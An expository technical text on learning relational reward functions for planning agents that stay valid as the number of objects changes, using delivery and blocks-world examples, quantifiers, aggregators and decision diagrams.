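# Learning relational reward functions that stay valid when the number of objects changes

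## Planning tasks, objects and learned rewards

A relational reward function scores a situation by the objects in it and the relations among them, such as which boxes are in which city or which block lies on which. An agent that plans needs a score of this kind to prefer one outcome to another. Programs often infer this score from examples of good behaviour, which mostly come from tasks with a handful of objects, but the next task may have ten objects or fifty. Researchers study whether the inferred score still applies to such tasks and still favours the right outcomes. They use the language of AI planning to describe tasks, and methods from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards, to infer an objective.

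### Domains, instances and states

A common example is a delivery task in which trucks carry boxes between cities. Boutilier, Reiter and Price introduced it in 2001, and *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014) describes it as a standard example for exact solution methods. The version below follows *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (Khardon and Sanner, 2017), which writes the task out in full under the name BoxWorld.

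A predicate is a property or relation that either holds of some objects or does not. The delivery task needs three:

- BoxIn(b, c): box b is in city c
- BoxOn(b, t): box b is on truck t
- TruckIn(t, c): truck t is in city c

The lowercase letters are variables. Replacing them with particular objects gives a ground atom, such as BoxIn(box1, Paris), which is true or false at any moment. A state is the set of all ground atoms that are true at a given moment, and any ground atom not in the set is false.

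The three types of action are load(b, t, c), unload(b, t, c) and drive(t, c, c′). Each has a condition that must hold before the action can work, a list of atoms that become true and a list of atoms that stop being true. Loading box b onto truck t in city c works only if the box and the truck are both in c. It then adds BoxOn(b, t) and deletes BoxIn(b, c). In Khardon and Sanner's version, loading and unloading succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the state unchanged, while driving always succeeds.

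Predicates and action types together make up a planning domain, which contains no particular boxes or trucks. An instance is one task of the domain, with its own objects, initial state and objective, and its size is the number of its objects. Here is an instance with three boxes:

- Objects: box1, box2, box3; truck1; London, Paris
- Initial state: { BoxIn(box1, London), BoxIn(box2, London), BoxIn(box3, Paris), TruckIn(truck1, London) }

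If the agent carries out load(box1, truck1, London) and the action succeeds, the new state is { BoxOn(box1, truck1), BoxIn(box2, London), BoxIn(box3, Paris), TruckIn(truck1, London) }.

The instance has eleven ground atoms: six for boxes in cities, three for boxes on the truck and two for the truck's position. Each box has three possible places and the truck has two, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible states. With four boxes there are 162 states, and with fifty there are about 1.4 × 10²⁴.

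A statement about particular objects, such as "box3 is in Paris", is ground. A statement with variables or classes in place of named objects, such as "every box is in Paris", is lifted. The domain is also lifted, since load(b, t, c) describes loading any box.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each instance of the delivery domain yields a separate MDP. *First Order Decision Diagrams for Relational MDPs* (Wang, Joshi and Khardon, 2011) therefore treats the lifted description as a family of MDPs, one for every choice of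 objects.

The reward R(s) is the number the agent receives in state s, though some authors let it depend on the action as well. In Khardon and Sanner's main example, the agent receives 10 in every step in which at least one box is in Paris, and 0 otherwise.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now and at every later step has a total value of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.

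The value function V gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it behaves as well as possible from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Take a state in which no box is in Paris yet, but one is on a truck that is. Unloading it succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to a state worth 100; otherwise the agent is where it was. So V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × V), which gives V ≈ 89, the figure Khardon and Sanner report.

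A policy gives the action to take in each state. An optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. In the example, it unloads a box if a truck in Paris is carrying one. If the only loaded truck is in London, it first drives that truck to Paris.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behavior, whereas reinforcement learning uses rewards to find a policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the input as an MDP without its reward function and a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The output is a reward function that best explains the demonstrations. For the delivery task, the demonstrations might be recordings of a dispatcher moving three boxes from London to Paris, and the output would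 be a function that scores states so that moving the boxes that way is the best thing to do.

Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each feature φᵢ is a number that a program can read off the state. Learning the reward then means finding the weights w₁ to wₖ.

Demonstrations alone never determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstrations, as Ng and Russell noted when they set out the problem in 2000. Every IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. The methods also usually assume that the expert acts close to optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this assumption fails for people who are still learning the task,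 such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is useful when the reward is hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into dense motorway traffic. A designer might give +1 for every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it and −1 for every action that does the opposite. This reward ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and balance them by trial and error. Recordings of ordinary drivers, from which a reward can be learned, are much easier to get than a well-balanced handwritten reward.

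A reward is often a shorter description of a task than the expert's policy, which is a reason to learn the reward instead of copying the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of building one tower out of all the available blocks, which takes a fairly intricate policy but a very simple reward. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell made the same argument for rewards in general, and also saw recovered rewards as possible models of how people and animals learn.

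Rewards are mostly learned on small tasks, mainly because larger ones require too much computation. Most IRL algorithms repeatedly try a candidate reward, compute the best behaviour under it, compare that with the demonstrations and adjust. Munzer and colleagues note that each round requires solving an MDP, and the state counts above show how large that MDP would be with fifty boxes. Generalized planning, a neighbouring field that looks for one policy that solves every instance of a domain, is also limited to small training tasks. Geffner and Bonet (2026), in *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, describe methods that search all the reachable transitions of one or two small training instances, with results that are expected to hold for the whole class. In their version of a delivery domain, two four-by-four instances contain 42,473 transitions. The class is often infinite, so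 it includes instances larger than any used in training.

The designer also does not always know how many objects a task will involve. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots outside the controlled surroundings of a factory meet combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody can list beforehand.

### A fourth box

Suppose that an IRL program has learned from the three-box instance. It used one feature per box: φ₁(s) is 1 if BoxIn(box1, Paris) is true in s and 0 if it is false, and φ₂ and φ₃ do the same for box2 and box3. The program returned the weights w = (1, 1, 1), so that

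R(s) = 1·φ₁(s) + 1·φ₂(s) + 1·φ₃(s).

In the initial state, only box3 is in Paris, so the features are (0, 0, 1) and the reward is 1. The reward is 3 when all three boxes have been delivered, so it works as intended on this instance.

If the agent now gets an instance with a fourth box, there are four features, one per box, but only three weights, so the weighted sum is undefined. If a programmer sets the missing weight to 0, the agent gains nothing by delivering box4, because states that differ only in whether box4 is in London or Paris get the same reward. Setting it to 1 gives the intended result, but the reason for choosing 1 is that box4 is a box like the others, and the three weights do not encode that. The problem is worse in an instance with three new boxes, box5 to box7, because none of them has a weight, even though the number of boxes is the same as before.

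Lang, Toussaint and Kersting (2012), in *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem as one of state representation. If a state is a plain list of attributes, "object 1 is on object 2" and "object 5 is on object 4" are unrelated attributes, and every new object creates a situation the model does not cover. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, attribute the difficulty to the way IRL is set up, which is to learn a reward for one concrete MDP. In their example of folding clothes, the outline of a hoodie has a different number of edges from that of a T-shirt, so a reward tied to the particular edges of one garment does not fit the other, but a reward for the relation "symmetric" can apply to both.

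The lifted form of the delivery reward is

R(s) = Σ_b [BoxIn(b, Paris)],

where b runs over all the boxes of the instance and the bracket is 1 if the atom inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In words: one point for every box in Paris. Khardon and Sanner use a reward of this form, with 10 points per box. It has a single weight, which belongs to the class of boxes.

Lifted objectives can also be conditions that a state either meets or fails to meet. These conditions use quantifiers, operators that specify how many members of a class must satisfy a condition. The two basic quantifiers are the universal ∀, "for every", and the existential ∃, "for at least one". The formula ∀b BoxIn(b, Paris) is true if every box is in Paris, and ∃b BoxIn(b, Paris) is true if at least one is. On the three-box instance, the universal formula means "box1 is in Paris and box2 is in Paris and box3 is in Paris",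 and the existential formula means the same with "or" in place of "and". Wang and colleagues stress that the written-out list grows with every box, while the quantified formula stays the same.

Counting 1 for a true condition and 0 for a false one, the four rewards compare as follows.

| State | Ground weights (1, 1, 1) | Σ_b [BoxIn(b, Paris)] | ∀b BoxIn(b, Paris) | ∃b BoxIn(b, Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
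| Three boxes, only box3 in Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three boxes, all in Paris | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four boxes, all but box4 in Paris | no value | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Four boxes, all in Paris | no value | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The three lifted rewards have a value in every row, but each sets a different objective. Under the existential reward, an agent is finished as soon as one box arrives, while under the universal reward it gets no reward until every box has arrived. A reward can therefore have a value at every size and still be the wrong one, so having a value is not enough to make it valid at a new size.

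### The blocks world

Many experiments on learning relational rewards use a simpler domain, the blocks world, which planning researchers have used since the early 1970s. It consists of blocks and a floor. Its main predicates are on(x, y), "x is directly on y", and clear(x), "x is a block with nothing on it". In Munzer and colleagues' version, blocks can also be red or blue, and the agent can either move a block or wait. The action move(x, y) puts block x on y, and requires that no other block is on x or, if y is a block, on y. The action wait changes nothing.

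With three blocks, where b is on a and both a and c are on the floor, the state is { on(a, floor), on(b, a), on(c, floor), clear(b), clear(c) }, leaving out the atoms for colours and types. The action move(c, b) creates a single tower, replacing on(c, floor) with on(c, b) and removing clear(b).

The domain is easy to draw and enlarge, and the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, four blocks 73, five blocks 501 and six blocks 4,051. Munzer and colleagues define two tasks in it. The reward is 1 for "stack" when all the blocks are stacked and 1 for "unstack" when all of them are on the floor; otherwise it is 0. For blocks a, b and c, a ground version of "unstack" is "on(a, floor) and on(b, floor) and on(c, floor)", which does not cover a fourth block, just as the three weights did not cover box4. The lifted version is ∀x on(x, floor), where x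 ranges over all the blocks, so it applies to any number of them.

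## What it means for a reward to stay valid at another size

A lifted reward can be "valid at another size" in several senses, ranging from returning any value at all when the number of objects changes to returning the correct one. Four conditions distinguish these senses.

Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, treat a state as a relational structure, meaning the set O of the instance's objects and the relations among them. A reward function R gives a plan p the utility U_R(p), the discounted sum of the rewards along p, or the expected value of that sum if actions can fail. Let U*(p) be the utility that the person setting the task intends p to have.

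- Value at every size: R(s) is a number for every state s over every finite set of objects.
- Renaming invariance: let σ be a one-to-one mapping from O onto a set of objects O′, and let σ(s) be the state that results from replacing each object o in s with σ(o). Then R(σ(s)) = R(s).
- Correct ranking: in every instance, and for any two plans p and q of that instance, U_R(p) ≥ U_R(q) exactly when U*(p) ≥ U*(q).
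- Comparable magnitudes: there are constants a > 0 and b, the same for all instances, such that U_R(p) = a·U*(p) + b for every plan p of every instance.

Comparable magnitudes imply correct ranking, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a haulier values every delivered box equally, so the intended reward is the number of boxes in Paris, while R is the share of the boxes that are in Paris. In an instance with n boxes, the share is the count divided by n, so both rewards rank that instance's plans the same way. Now suppose the haulier has one truck and two customers, and can deliver either 3 of the first customer's 3 boxes or 10 of the second customer's 50. The share is higher for the first customer's order, 1 against 0.2, even though the count is higher for the second's, 10 against 3.

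### What the syntax of a formula guarantees

A first-order formula combines predicates and variables with "and", "or", "not", ∀ and ∃. If a formula contains no object names and every variable is bound by a quantifier, a reward that is 1 where the formula is true and 0 elsewhere is defined for any finite number of objects. The state determines which ground atoms are true, the connectives combine those truth values, and each quantifier can be evaluated by checking the objects one by one.

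Renaming invariance follows in the same way, by working up from the atoms. An atom is true of some objects in s exactly when it is true of their replacements in σ(s). "And", "or" and "not" preserve this match. The quantifiers do too, because σ reaches every object of the new state, so a condition that holds for every object in s holds for every object in σ(s). Drexler and colleagues give the general result for structures without names as a standard lemma.

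The proviso about names applies to ∀b BoxIn(b, Paris), which contains the name Paris. If a renaming swaps London and Paris, a state with every box in Paris becomes a state with every box in London, and the formula becomes false. The definition of isomorphism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* requires a renaming to also carry whatever a name denotes in one structure to whatever it denotes in the other. The formula is therefore invariant only under renamings that leave Paris fixed, so boxes are interchangeable but Paris cannot be exchanged for another city. In an instance without Paris, the formula has no value.

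Drexler and colleagues use a device from earlier planning research that removes the name. For each atom in an instance's goal, they add a permanent atom with a new predicate to the state. If the goal contains BoxIn(box1, Paris), every state of the instance contains BoxIn_g(box1, Paris), which no action can change. The objective then becomes

∀b ∀c ( BoxIn_g(b, c) → BoxIn(b, c) ),

or "every box is in the city that the goal assigns to it". This formula names nothing, and it also works when different boxes have different destinations.

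Renaming invariance greatly reduces the number of situations that a reward has to distinguish. Drexler and colleagues give the example of a robot with two grippers that carries n balls from one room to another. The task has more than 2ⁿ reachable states, but only 6n that differ by more than a renaming. For fifty balls, that is 300 states instead of over 10¹⁵. In the delivery task with fifty boxes, one truck and two fixed cities, the 1.4 × 10²⁴ states reduce to 2,652, which differ only in how many boxes are in each city, how many are on the truck and where the truck is.

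Syntax that lets a reward function apply to any number of objects does not guarantee that it ranks outcomes correctly or gives rewards of comparable magnitude at different sizes. Similarly, a policy can apply at every size without working at every size. The algorithm in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) lifts the rules it learns so that they apply to any number of objects. But the theorem that the resulting policy solves problems of any size needs further assumptions about the problems, including that the agent can achieve the parts of the goal independently and in any order.

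### Three boxes, then five

"All boxes delivered" and "at least three boxes delivered" can both be written as first-order formulas. The second is true when there are three different boxes x, y and z that are each in Paris. In an instance with three boxes, the two formulas are true in the same states, so they give every plan the same utility, and no demonstration with three boxes can distinguish them. With five boxes, they differ whenever three or four have arrived.

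The choice between "all delivered" and "at least three delivered" changes which plan is best. Suppose that five boxes and the truck start in London, that loading and unloading always succeed, and that the truck can hold any number of boxes. One plan is to load all five boxes, drive to Paris and unload them, which delivers the third box after 9 actions and the fifth after 11. Another is to take three boxes first and return for the other two, which delivers the third box after 7 actions and the fifth after 13. The reward is 1 in every step in which the formula is true, and γ = 0.9, so a formula that becomes true after t actions and stays true is worth 10 × 0.9ᵗ. The single trip is better under "all delivered" (3.14 against 2.54), while the two trips are better under "at least three delivered" (4.78 against 3.87).

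Both plans eventually deliver every box, but the two rewards rank them in opposite orders, so at most one can match a given intention. The syntax of the rewards does not show which one does, if either, or how large the reward should be for each order size. "All delivered" gives a reward of 1 for a complete order, whether it has three boxes or fifty. This suits a customer who cares only about completeness, but not one who values larger complete orders more.

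A different difficulty arises when a dispatcher asks for four fifths of the boxes. The table shows how many boxes must reach Paris if the request means "at least four fifths".

| Boxes in the instance | All | At least three | At least four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 3 | 40 |

Four fifths of three boxes is 2.4, which gives three if rounded up and two if rounded to the nearest whole number. A dispatcher who was thinking of large consignments, and was willing to leave a few boxes behind, may have no view about three boxes. U* is unclear at that size, so there is nothing definite to test a reward against.

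### The class a quantifier ranges over

New objects may also have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the delivery domain has a predicate In(x, c), where x can be any cargo. If the cargo consists of three boxes, "everything is in Paris", ∀x In(x, Paris), agrees with "every box is in Paris", ∀x (Box(x) → In(x, Paris)). If a lamp is then added at the London depot, the first formula is false until the lamp is in Paris too, but the second is unaffected.

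Logicians call this restriction of a quantifier to a class relativization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it to a property called Extension, which means that a statement keeps its truth value when the universe grows but the classes in the statement keep the same members. Every relativized quantifier has this property, but ∀ alone does not. Westerståhl (2012), in *Explaining Quantifier Restriction*, illustrates the restriction with "Most students came to the party". Its truth does not depend on how many non-students were at the party or how many people were neither students nor guests. In the delivery task, the corresponding objects are lamps in Paris and lamps elsewhere. Both matter because a lamp in London does not affect ∃x In(x, Paris), but a lamp in Paris makes it true before any box has arrived.

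In the reward grammar that Xie and colleagues use, a quantifier can range over either the extension of a predicate, meaning all the objects for which the predicate is true, or the whole universe. The narrower class is not always better. Someone clearing out the London depot does want the lamp moved. And if the three original boxes all happen to be red, "every red box is in Paris" fits them as well, but a blue fourth box would not affect the reward. The blocks-world reward ∀x on(x, floor) also works only if x ranges over blocks. If x could also be the floor, the formula would require the floor to be on itself and would never be true.

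### A task as an ordering of states

Xie and colleagues define a planning task as a pair ⟨D, ≺⟩, where D is a planning domain and ≺ is a partial ordering over states. If s ≺ t means that t is better than s, a delivery task might set s ≺ t whenever s and t contain the same boxes and t has more of them in Paris. Because the ordering is partial, it can leave some pairs of states unranked, such as those between which a dispatcher has no preference. Each planning problem still has its own reward function, but the task need not specify that function's numerical values. They prefer an ordering to a policy because a learned policy may not generalize when there are infinitely many possible actions.

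The definition avoids the choice between count and share, since both order the states of an instance the same way. But it leaves out strength of preference, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one route delivers three of five boxes to Paris for certain, and another delivers all five with probability 0.5 and none otherwise. If having zero, three and five boxes in Paris is worth 0, 3 and 5, the safe route is better, with a value of 3 against an expected 2.5. If the values are 0, 1 and 5, the gamble is better, with an expected 2.5 against 1. Both sets of values order the states the same way. Such choices can arise in the planning problems of Xie and colleagues, which include transition probabilities.

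An ordering of states also does not determine an ordering of plans. The single trip and the two trips end with the same five boxes in Paris and differ only in what happens along the way. To rank plans, Xie and colleagues score each one by how consistently its later states rank above its earlier ones. Their method learns one set of weights for all the problems in a domain but compares states only within a problem, so it does not directly constrain how a state with three boxes compares with a state with fifty.

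### When the intention changes with the number of objects

Correct ranking presupposes an intended utility for every instance, but people may not have one that covers all sizes. A customer with three boxes may want all of them delivered, but with fifty may accept forty-five rather than pay for another trip. If so, intentions change with size, and there is no single intention for a reward to match.

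But a preference that changes with size can be written as a function of size. Let n be the number of boxes and d the number delivered, and let the reward be 1 if d ≥ k(n), where k(n) is n for up to ten boxes and 0.9n, rounded up, for more than ten. This rule requires three deliveries out of three and forty-five out of fifty. Any preference about which boxes are delivered can be written as a function of n and d, provided that it treats the boxes alike and ignores other objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a quantifier over classes that is unaffected by renaming objects depends only on the sizes of the parts into which those classes divide the universe. Here the parts are the delivered and the undelivered boxes. A preference about relations, such as which block lies on which, depends on more than these counts, but it can still depend on the number of objects.

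As an example of how abrupt such a change could be, the encyclopedia gives the invented word "evso", which means "every" in universes with fewer than ten elements and "some" in larger ones. Extension rules this word out, because adding a lamp as the tenth object could change the truth of a statement about boxes. Extension does not rule out "every box if there are fewer than ten boxes, otherwise at least one", which depends only on the boxes and where they are.

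The reply therefore shows that one utility can cover all sizes, but it makes that utility harder to learn. If k(n) can be anything, k(3) provides no information about k(50). Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) make a similar point about predicting a quantity from a set or graph in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*. They assume that the correct answers at all sizes come from one rule, which they picture as a weighted sum of patterns with the same weights at every size. They note that without such a link, data at one size would contain no information about an arbitrary target at another.

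In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) start by choosing which small inputs are equivalent to which large ones, and they say the choice depends on the data and the task. One option is to pad an input with zeros, which for the delivery task means adding undelivered boxes. Three boxes delivered out of three is then equivalent to three out of six, and the number delivered is the same in both cases. Another option is to duplicate every element, which makes three out of three equivalent to six out of six and leaves the share delivered unchanged. Levin and colleagues trained neural networks on small sets of points and tested them on larger ones. A network that averages over the points did best when the target depended on the distribution the points were drawn from, and one that takes a maximum did best when the target was the largest distance from the origin. These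 were prediction tasks without an agent or a reward, but they show that a network can accept inputs of any size and still do poorly at a new size.

Even with a correct link, learning may still take many samples. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that, under one common smoothness assumption, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of samples, while the error across all larger sizes falls only as a power of the logarithm of that number. If both powers are 1, halving the error at the training size takes twice as many samples, but halving it across larger sizes means squaring the number of samples, for example from a thousand to a million. A stronger smoothness assumption removes this gap. Neither result helps with a customer who has never thought about fifty boxes, because the customer may have no preference at that size to learn until someone asks.

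## Quantifiers and aggregators over a class of objects

Quantifiers and aggregators are standard ways of turning two numbers into a reward: n, the number of boxes in the instance, and k, the number of them that are in Paris. Five common ones are:

- All: 1 if k = n, and 0 otherwise
- Some: 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise
- Exactly m: 1 if k = m, and 0 otherwise
- Count: k
- Average: k/n

The table gives their values for 5, 10 and 100 boxes, with m = 4.

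| Boxes in Paris | All | Some | Exactly 4 | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 9 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 of 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 99 of 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Under "some", "exactly four" and the count, the reward for delivering four boxes doesn't depend on the total number of boxes, but under the average it falls from 0.8 with five boxes to 0.04 with a hundred. Delivering every box always gives a reward of 1 under "all", "some" and the average, while the count rises from 5 to 100. "Exactly four" gives no reward for delivering every box at any of these sizes, although it would agree with "all" in an instance with four boxes.

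### What one more box earns

If the reward is for "all boxes are in Paris", it increases only when the last box arrives, and if it is for "some box is in Paris", only when the first does. If 97 of 100 boxes are in Paris and there is time to deliver only two more, those two add nothing to either reward, but they add 2 to a reward that counts the boxes in Paris and 0.02 to one that averages over all the boxes. Under "exactly four", the fourth box adds 1 and the fifth removes it, so an agent with five boxes in Paris can increase its reward by driving one back to London. Someone who says "four boxes" usually means "at least four", which doesn't reward the agent for removing a box.

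Even under an "all" reward, an agent that plans ahead gains value by unloading a single box, but the gain is smaller when more boxes remain. Suppose the truck is in Paris with the last r boxes on board, unloading always succeeds, and γ = 0.9. The agent starts receiving a reward of 1 per step after r actions, so the state's value is 10 × 0.9ʳ. Unloading one box raises this value from 5.90 to 6.56 when five are on board, but only from 0.052 to 0.057 when fifty are.

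The position of a single quantifier can determine whether a penalty depends on all objects satisfying a condition or on how many fail to. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extends PDDL, the standard language for writing planning tasks, to include preferences with penalties for violating them. One example is a preference that tourists visit Paris at some point during the plan. If "for every tourist" is inside the preference, there is one preference, and the penalty is 1 whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. If it is outside, there is one preference per tourist, and the penalty is the number who miss Paris. The planner minimises the sum of this penalty and ten times the fuel used. With 100 tourists, taking all of them to Paris instead of none is worth up to 10 units of fuel if the quantifier is outside, but only 0.1 units if it is inside.

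The choice between a sum and an average also matters when the number of objects changes. In *Solving Relational MDPs with Exogenous Events and Additive Rewards*, Joshi, Khardon and colleagues (2013) study a truck that restocks shops, with the fraction of non-empty shops as the reward. They use an average instead of a sum for technical convenience and note that the result is the same up to a multiplicative factor. That factor is 1/n, where n is the number of shops, so the two rewards differ between instances in the same way as the haulier's count and share. If the reward has another term that isn't divided by n, such as the price of fuel, the choice also affects which plan is best within an instance.

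### Minimum and maximum

The minimum and maximum are most useful for graded quantities, such as each box's arrival time. In the previous section, one plan moved all five boxes in a single trip, and the other moved three and then two. The arrival times under each plan, measured in actions, are as follows.

| | Single trip | Two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival times | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 5, 6, 7, 12, 13 |
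| Minimum | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 9 | 8.6 |
| Maximum | 11 | 13 |

An agent that minimises the latest arrival time takes the single trip, while one that minimises the earliest or the average arrival time makes two trips. Under the maximum, delivering a box earlier helps only while it is the last to arrive. The average gives every box the same weight, so it can hide one very late delivery. If 99 boxes arrive after 5 hours and one arrives after 30, the average is 5.25 hours and the maximum is 30.

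Adding another box's arrival time can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, and can move the average in either direction. A 12-hour limit on the latest arrival therefore tends to become harder to meet as orders include more boxes, even if the agent handles each box as well as before.

For values of 0 and 1, the maximum and minimum are the two basic quantifiers, "some" and "all". If each box has the value 1 when it is in Paris and 0 otherwise, the maximum is 1 exactly when some box is in Paris, and the minimum is 1 exactly when all the boxes are. The pairing reverses for arrival times, because lower values are better. The maximum is then the latest arrival, which is within 12 hours exactly when all the boxes arrive within 12 hours.

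### The order of quantifiers

Two statements can contain the same quantifiers and still set different objectives:

- ∃d ∀p In(p, d): there is a depot that holds every product
- ∀p ∃d In(p, d): every product is in some depot

Suppose a company has two products and two depots, with flour only in the north depot and salt only in the south depot.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flour | 1 | 0 |
| Salt | 0 | 1 |

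The value of ∃d ∀p is the maximum of the column minimums. Both minimums are 0, so the value is 0, meaning that no depot holds every product. The value of ∀p ∃d is the minimum of the row maximums. Both maximums are 1, so the value is 1, meaning that every product is in at least one depot. A customer who wants to collect a whole order from one depot needs ∃d ∀p, while a manager who only wants every product to be in stock somewhere needs ∀p ∃d.

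If one depot holds every product, every product is in some depot, so ∃d ∀p implies ∀p ∃d. The reverse fails, as the table shows. But the two formulas are equivalent when an instance has only one depot or only one product. We therefore cannot tell from a single-depot company's demonstrations which formula the expert has in mind, and the difference appears only when the company opens a second depot.

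Joshi, Kersting and Khardon, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Generalized First Order Decision Diagrams*, give the example of a company that must hold a meeting of all its employees. The goal is that there is one location where every employee is. Swapping the quantifiers would change the goal to every employee being in some location, which is already true before anyone moves.

### Building functions from aggregators

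The first-order decision diagrams of Wang and colleagues cannot express the meeting goal. Such a diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, each an atom such as In(b, c), and every path ends at a non-negative number. To evaluate the diagram in a state, a program follows the path for every assignment of objects to the variables and takes the largest number reached.

Suppose a diagram tests p(x) and then q(y), and ends at 1 if both are true and at 0 otherwise. In a state with two objects, a and b, where only p(a) and q(b) are true, the assignment x = a, y = b leads to 1 and the other three lead to 0. The maximum is 1, so the diagram is equivalent to ∃x ∃y (p(x) ∧ q(y)). Because the program always takes the maximum, diagrams that end only at 0 or 1 can express only existential statements, such as "some box is in Paris".

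Generalised first-order decision diagrams put a list of variables in front of the flowchart, each with its own aggregator. For "all the boxes are in one city", the list is "maximum over c, minimum over b", and the flowchart has one test, In(b, c), which leads to 10 if true and 0 if false. Suppose box b₁ is in city c₁ and box b₂ is in city c₂. The program starts at the right-hand end of the list:

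1. For c₁, the boxes give 10 and 0, so the minimum is 0.
2. For c₂, the boxes give 0 and 10, so the minimum is 0.
3. The maximum over the two cities is 0, so the state earns nothing.

If both boxes were in c₁, step 1 would give 10, and so would the whole diagram. Joshi, Kersting and Khardon show that diagrams of this kind whose paths end in 0 or 1 and whose lists contain only minimum and maximum express the same functions as first-order formulas without free variables or function symbols. The list can also contain aggregators such as the sum, mean, product and variance.

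The 2013 work on restocking shops gives an example reward that combines two aggregators. It takes the maximum over trucks t of the average over shops s of a value that is 1 if s is not empty, 0.1 if s is empty but t is there, and 0 otherwise. With four shops, two of them stocked and a truck at each of the other two, either truck gives an average of (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.525, so the reward is 0.525. Only one truck waiting at an empty shop can add to the reward, however many trucks the company has. If the average came first, the maximum would be taken separately for each shop, so both trucks would count and the reward would be (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.55.

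Planning with decision diagrams also requires adding functions and taking the larger of two. The simplest method applies the operation at the end of each path, before aggregating, but it is correct only for certain pairs of operation and aggregator. Addition works with averages, since adding 2 to the average of 1, 2 and 3 gives 4, and so does averaging 3, 4 and 5. Adding 2 to the sum of 1, 2 and 3 gives 8, but adding 2 to each number first gives a sum of 12, and this error grows with every extra member of the class. The method also fails when taking the larger of an average and another value. The larger of 4 and the mean of 1, 5 and 3 is 4, but replacing each value below 4 with 4 first gives a mean of 4.33. Joshi, Kersting and Khardon work out a complete planning method only for rewards with existential quantifiers followed by universal ones. Joshi and Khardon, with other colleagues, later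 needed a new method for averages.

### Utilities attached to clauses

Another approach is to write ordinary logical formulas and attach numbers to them. Nath and Domingos (2009), in *A Language for Relational Decision Theory*, do this with Markov logic decision networks. They start from Markov logic, in which each formula has a weight. A positive weight makes a state more probable the more true groundings, or ground versions, of the formula it contains. A decision network adds a utility weight, so it is a set of triples (Fᵢ, wᵢ, uᵢ) of a formula, a probability weight and a utility weight. The utility of a state is

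U = Σᵢ uᵢ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of true groundings of Fᵢ in the state, given the agent's actions and the evidence.

The utility is therefore linear in the number of true groundings. A utility weight of 10 on BoxIn(b, Paris) gives the earlier reward of 10 points per box. In logic, a free variable b in a clause conventionally means "for every b", but here the utility counts each b that makes the clause true. To reward complete delivery once, a designer could instead attach the utility to a variable-free atom, AllDelivered, which is true exactly when every box is in Paris and has one grounding regardless of the number of boxes.

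Linearity also makes the agent risk-neutral in the number of true groundings, because the expected utility, Σᵢ uᵢ E[nᵢ], depends only on the expected counts. In the earlier choice between three boxes for certain and an even chance of all five or none, an agent whose only utility is a positive one on BoxIn(b, Paris) always takes the certain three. Representing a customer's strong preference for complete orders requires an additional formula.

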